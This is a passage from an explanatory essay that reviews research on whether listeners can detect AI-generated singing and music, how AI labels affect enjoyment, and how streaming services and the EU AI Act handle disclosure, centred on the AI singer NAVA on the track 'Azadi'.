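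Experience helped too. With other factors held equal, the odds of a right answer were about 3.5 times higher for people who had played an instrument for over ten years than for those with less than a year's practice, and about 2.4 times higher for people who already knew about AI music services. Participants commented on vocals more than anything else, and remarks about vocals, sound and technical quality were more common with right answers than with wrong ones.

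Some people can hear a difference in AI singing. But the 75% comes from at most ten pairs of songs, and a couple of clumsy vocals could explain much of that result. The AI songs also date from February 2025 or earlier. Suno has since replaced its models, and listeners would probably do worse on the current ones.

Listeners did worse in other blind tests. In *How do authorship labels shape listeners' judgments of musical quality?*, a thesis with three preregistered studies, participants identified the source correctly about 44% of the time, and accuracy varied by genre. *Melody or Machine* (2025) describes a website where visitors compared pairs of songs and judged those from several AI models more realistic than the human ones.

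Musical training doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 melodies to 71 musically trained people and asked whether each came from a person, an AI or both together. The answers were only weakly linked to the true source, at 0.095 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). Participants misjudged 54.7% of the human melodies. However, these were bare melodies without singing, so listeners lacked the vocal clues that helped in the Suno test.

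Software can find traces of AI that people miss. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 361,000 tracks to test eleven automatic detectors and look for recurring flaws. Some flaws are musical, such as unusual chord sequences or passages that no player could perform. Others come from the decoder that rebuilds the sound, whose repeated expansion steps can leave regularly spaced peaks among the frequencies. Deezer's detector looks for peaks of this kind. The peaks are evidence of how a recording was made, but they can't be why it sounds unfeeling to a listener who can't hear them.

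### Flat voices

Research on speech suggests another explanation for the complaint. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested the kinds of voices that phone scammers might use. Most participants mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They treated monotone delivery as a sign of AI, even when a person was speaking, and distrusted voices that seemed too smooth.

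A different speech experiment found considerably better hearing. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports a d′ of 1.30 for telling human voices from generic AI ones. This measure compares how often listeners call a human voice human (H) with how often they call an AI voice human (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means listeners can't tell the voices apart. A listener with a d′ of 1.30 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 74% of the time. The two speech results differ mainly because the clips were different, so neither shows how well people recognise AI voices in general.

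If people hear flatness as artificial, techno's looped vocals are unusually hard to judge, because looping removes the small changes a singer makes from one line to the next. *When voices can be cloned* includes phrasing, dynamics, vibrato and expressive timing in what makes singing more than vocal tone. The fan may have correctly noticed that a preview lacked these, but blamed the AI for an effect of the genre.

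### What the 97% figure means

Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people can't tell fully AI-generated music from human music. This is the best-known statistic on the subject, and it comes from the same survey as the figures on public attitudes to training data. Ipsos ran the survey online in October 2025 with 9,000 adults. Participants heard three tracks and said whether each was fully AI-generated. All three were rock, two made by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

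O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that anyone who didn't get all three tracks right counted as failing. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would have a ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, or 12.5%, chance of passing, so 87.5% of people guessing this way would fail. The scoring also puts people with two right answers in the same group as people with none, so the result doesn't prove that everyone who failed was unable to hear any difference.

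But only about 270 of the 9,000 participants passed, whereas about 1,125 would have passed if they had all tossed coins. So either at least one of the tracks misled people, or many of them leaned towards the same answer. Very different audiences could produce this result, as two invented examples show. Both assume that a listener's three answers don't influence each other.

| Invented audience | First AI track right | Second AI track right | Human track right | All three right | Average per track |
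|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears no difference and calls any song human 80% of the time | 20% | 20% | 80% | 3.2% | 40% |
| Easily spots one AI track but falls for the other | 95% | 5% | 65% | 3.1% | 55% |

The second audience is good at recognizing one of the AI songs as AI, yet its headline figure would be almost the same as the first audience's. The number of right answers for each track would show which description is closer to the truth, but Deezer's announcement doesn't give it. Even detailed results for three rock songs would be weak evidence of whether listeners can recognize an AI voice singing in Persian on a techno track.

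The survey is better evidence of what people want. Of all respondents, 80% agreed that services should clearly label fully AI-generated music, and 52% felt uncomfortable at not being able to tell the difference. Among people who use streaming services, 40% said they would skip such music without listening and 66% said they would try it at least once out of curiosity, so some evidently agreed with both statements.

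### The same recording with a different label

In *AI composer bias* (2023), Shank, Stefanik and colleagues found that people liked classical excerpts less when they believed an AI had composed them. This belief made no difference to how much they liked electronic music, and the researchers suspected that this was because electronic music sounds like AI anyway.

*When Music is Made by AI*, by Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, describes three studies with German-speaking participants. In the second, which is the closest to "Azadi", 425 people rated electronic dance music. Telling them that a song was AI-generated did not lower their ratings, whether or not it had vocals, according to ProMarket's *Consumers prefer AI music until they're told it's AI* (2026). The third study, with 1,248 people, added pop songs and asked what participants would pay to listen. Disclosure lowered the amount, mainly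 among pop listeners.

Two results with dance music are encouraging for de Witte, but later work leaves it less clear whether the genre matters. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used AI to make 76 instrumental tracks in styles from swing to trance. They split 178 listeners into three groups, telling one that an AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks, and asking the third to guess the source. On a five-point scale, listeners rated the tracks 3.18 on average when told they were soundtracks and 2.88 when told they were AI. The researchers found no sign that this gap depended on genre, but with only about five tracks in each style, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

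They concluded that listeners' general attitudes to AI explained most of the label effect, because the gap was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for attitudes and personality. That conclusion seems too strong. The adjusted gap was still 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.43, which is consistent with no gap or with one larger than the original. The "soundtrack" label may also have raised ratings by making people think of films.

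People who were more positive about AI liked the music more, with a correlation of 0.37. De Witte's announcement could therefore please one fan and irritate another before either hears the track.

In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played eight short piano pieces, four by human composers and four by AI, to 300 American adults. The screen showed "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and the label was often false. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces with the human label and 50% of those with the AI label. They also found their stories slightly less engaging under the AI label, at 3.23 against 3.42 on a six-point scale. The label's effect on engagement was detectable but very small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in scores. Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the piece made no detectable difference.

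None of that music had singing. The thesis with the 44% accuracy rate did test songs with vocals, and found that listeners rated songs marked "Human-made" higher than the same songs marked "AI-made". Removing the vocals changed this gap only modestly, which suggests that the artificial singer isn't people's main objection to AI songs.

*An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a smaller experiment with sung pop, in which researchers in Singapore played eight Suno songs to 64 students and gave each song an invented composer, such as "TuneSoft" or "Victoria Moore". Students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when they thought an AI had composed the song. They were about 20 years old on average, and the songs were cheerful, so the result may not extend to a record about imprisonment and exile.

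These mixed results don't support a general rule that people enjoy music less once they know it's AI. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of the field, also concludes that the effects vary with genre, the response measured and the design of the experiment. There is little evidence that people enjoy dance music less when it is labelled as AI.

### Disliking the idea and disliking the song

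People may object to AI music in general and still enjoy a particular track. In research described in the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music. After listening for up to a minute, they rated the same AI-generated song as highly when it was labeled AI as when it was labeled human-made. But they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music, for example by sharing it.

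This fits the first reactions to "Azadi", which came before the release. Commenting publicly is also a kind of endorsement or refusal. Some of the critics may have liked the tracks when they heard them, which would be consistent with their criticism, because someone can enjoy a song and still think its maker should have hired a singer.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that after-the-fact answers, such as ratings, can't show whether a label changes what people perceive or what they are willing to say. For example, a participant who thinks AI exploits musicians may rate a song two out of five in protest.

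How much listeners like a piece may also affect whether they think a human made it. In Chang and Jing's blind test, listeners gave higher ratings to melodies they believed were human, even among melodies that all came from the AI. That belief may have raised their ratings, or they may have assumed that the melodies they liked were human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found the same link in visual art, where people tended to credit the works they liked to human artists. Anyone who had read de Witte's post already had a belief about NAVA's origin before judging the vocal, but someone who hears "Azadi" in a playlist could dislike the vocal first and conclude that it must be AI.

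### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments use an anonymous or invented composer, whereas de Witte's fans have opinions about her before they listen. Loyalty might make them more forgiving, or they might feel let down by an artist who used to work with a singer they admired.

The songs also carried no political message, which could matter more than anything else on the list. Wu and Holmes found that people sensed less intention to communicate in pieces labelled as AI, which may be why they imagined fewer stories. The label would then weaken a track meant to communicate something more than it weakens a piano piece. But "Composer: AI" gives listeners no person to think about, whereas Mehr and de Witte have both explained what they meant NAVA to express, so people might hear the intention as theirs.

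Knowing Persian probably helps a listener hear that the voice is AI. Participants in the Suno test often relied on pronunciation and on whether the lyrics made sense, and a Belgian who knows no Persian can use neither clue. An Iranian would notice a wrong vowel at once. About three quarters of the participants were native Portuguese speakers, and the sung pairs were in English. Their first language had no clear effect on their accuracy, but many of them presumably understood English well, so the result is weak evidence about techno fans who don't know Persian.

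A voice could also move listeners less when they understand less of it. Earlier research cited by Wu and Holmes found that Americans imagined more engaging stories while listening to Western classical music than to Chinese music. A foreign listener might also find a human Iranian singer distant, so if NAVA sounds distant to them, AI may not be the only reason.

In experiments, listeners typically sit at a computer, hear a short excerpt and rate it immediately. In a club, the bass covers much of the detail in a voice, people are moving and often talking, and nobody displays the composer's name. Small flaws would be harder to hear there, and most dancers wouldn't know whether to listen for them.

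### Labels on music services and in European law

Listeners who can't reliably hear that a voice is AI have to be told. By spring 2026 the large streaming services had started telling them, mostly on the honour system, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

| Service | What listeners may see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Transparency Tags, introduced in March 2026 | Record labels and distributors declare AI use |
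| Spotify | AI Credits, in a trial version since April 2026 | Record labels and distributors declare AI use |
| Deezer | A tag on fully AI-generated music | Deezer, using its own detector |

Spotify also introduced a "Verified by Spotify" badge, which it does not give to profiles that mainly represent AI-generated or AI-persona artists. A profile for NAVA would presumably not qualify, but the rule wouldn't affect de Witte's.

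Deezer probably wouldn't tag "Azadi" as AI, because only the singing appears to be AI-generated. On Apple Music and Spotify, a label would depend on what KNTXT or its distributor declared. It is unclear whether any service or shop shows an AI label on the record.

The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, three months before the release. Article 50 requires companies that supply AI generators to mark the output in a form software can read. An amendment passed that summer gave companies with generators already on the market a few more months to comply. The mark need not be noticeable to listeners, and it might not survive if a producer separates the vocal, stretches it and adds reverb.

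People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake have a separate duty to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles, for example, existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. NAVA looks and sounds like a real woman but doesn't copy an identifiable one, so it isn't clear that the definition covers the character. The duty is also lighter for clearly artistic works, where the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

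De Witte had told her fans that NAVA was AI, and Euronews put the words "AI singer" in its headline, so the critics of "Azadi" were objecting to something she had disclosed. Deception is a fair complaint about a case like the Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band that passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before the people behind it confirmed what it was.

De Witte's announcement doesn't reach everyone, though. A short credit such as "AI-generated vocals: NAVA, created by Farbod Mehr" would let people who find the track on a playlist know that the voice is AI, and the dance music experiments suggest this would reduce their enjoyment only a little.
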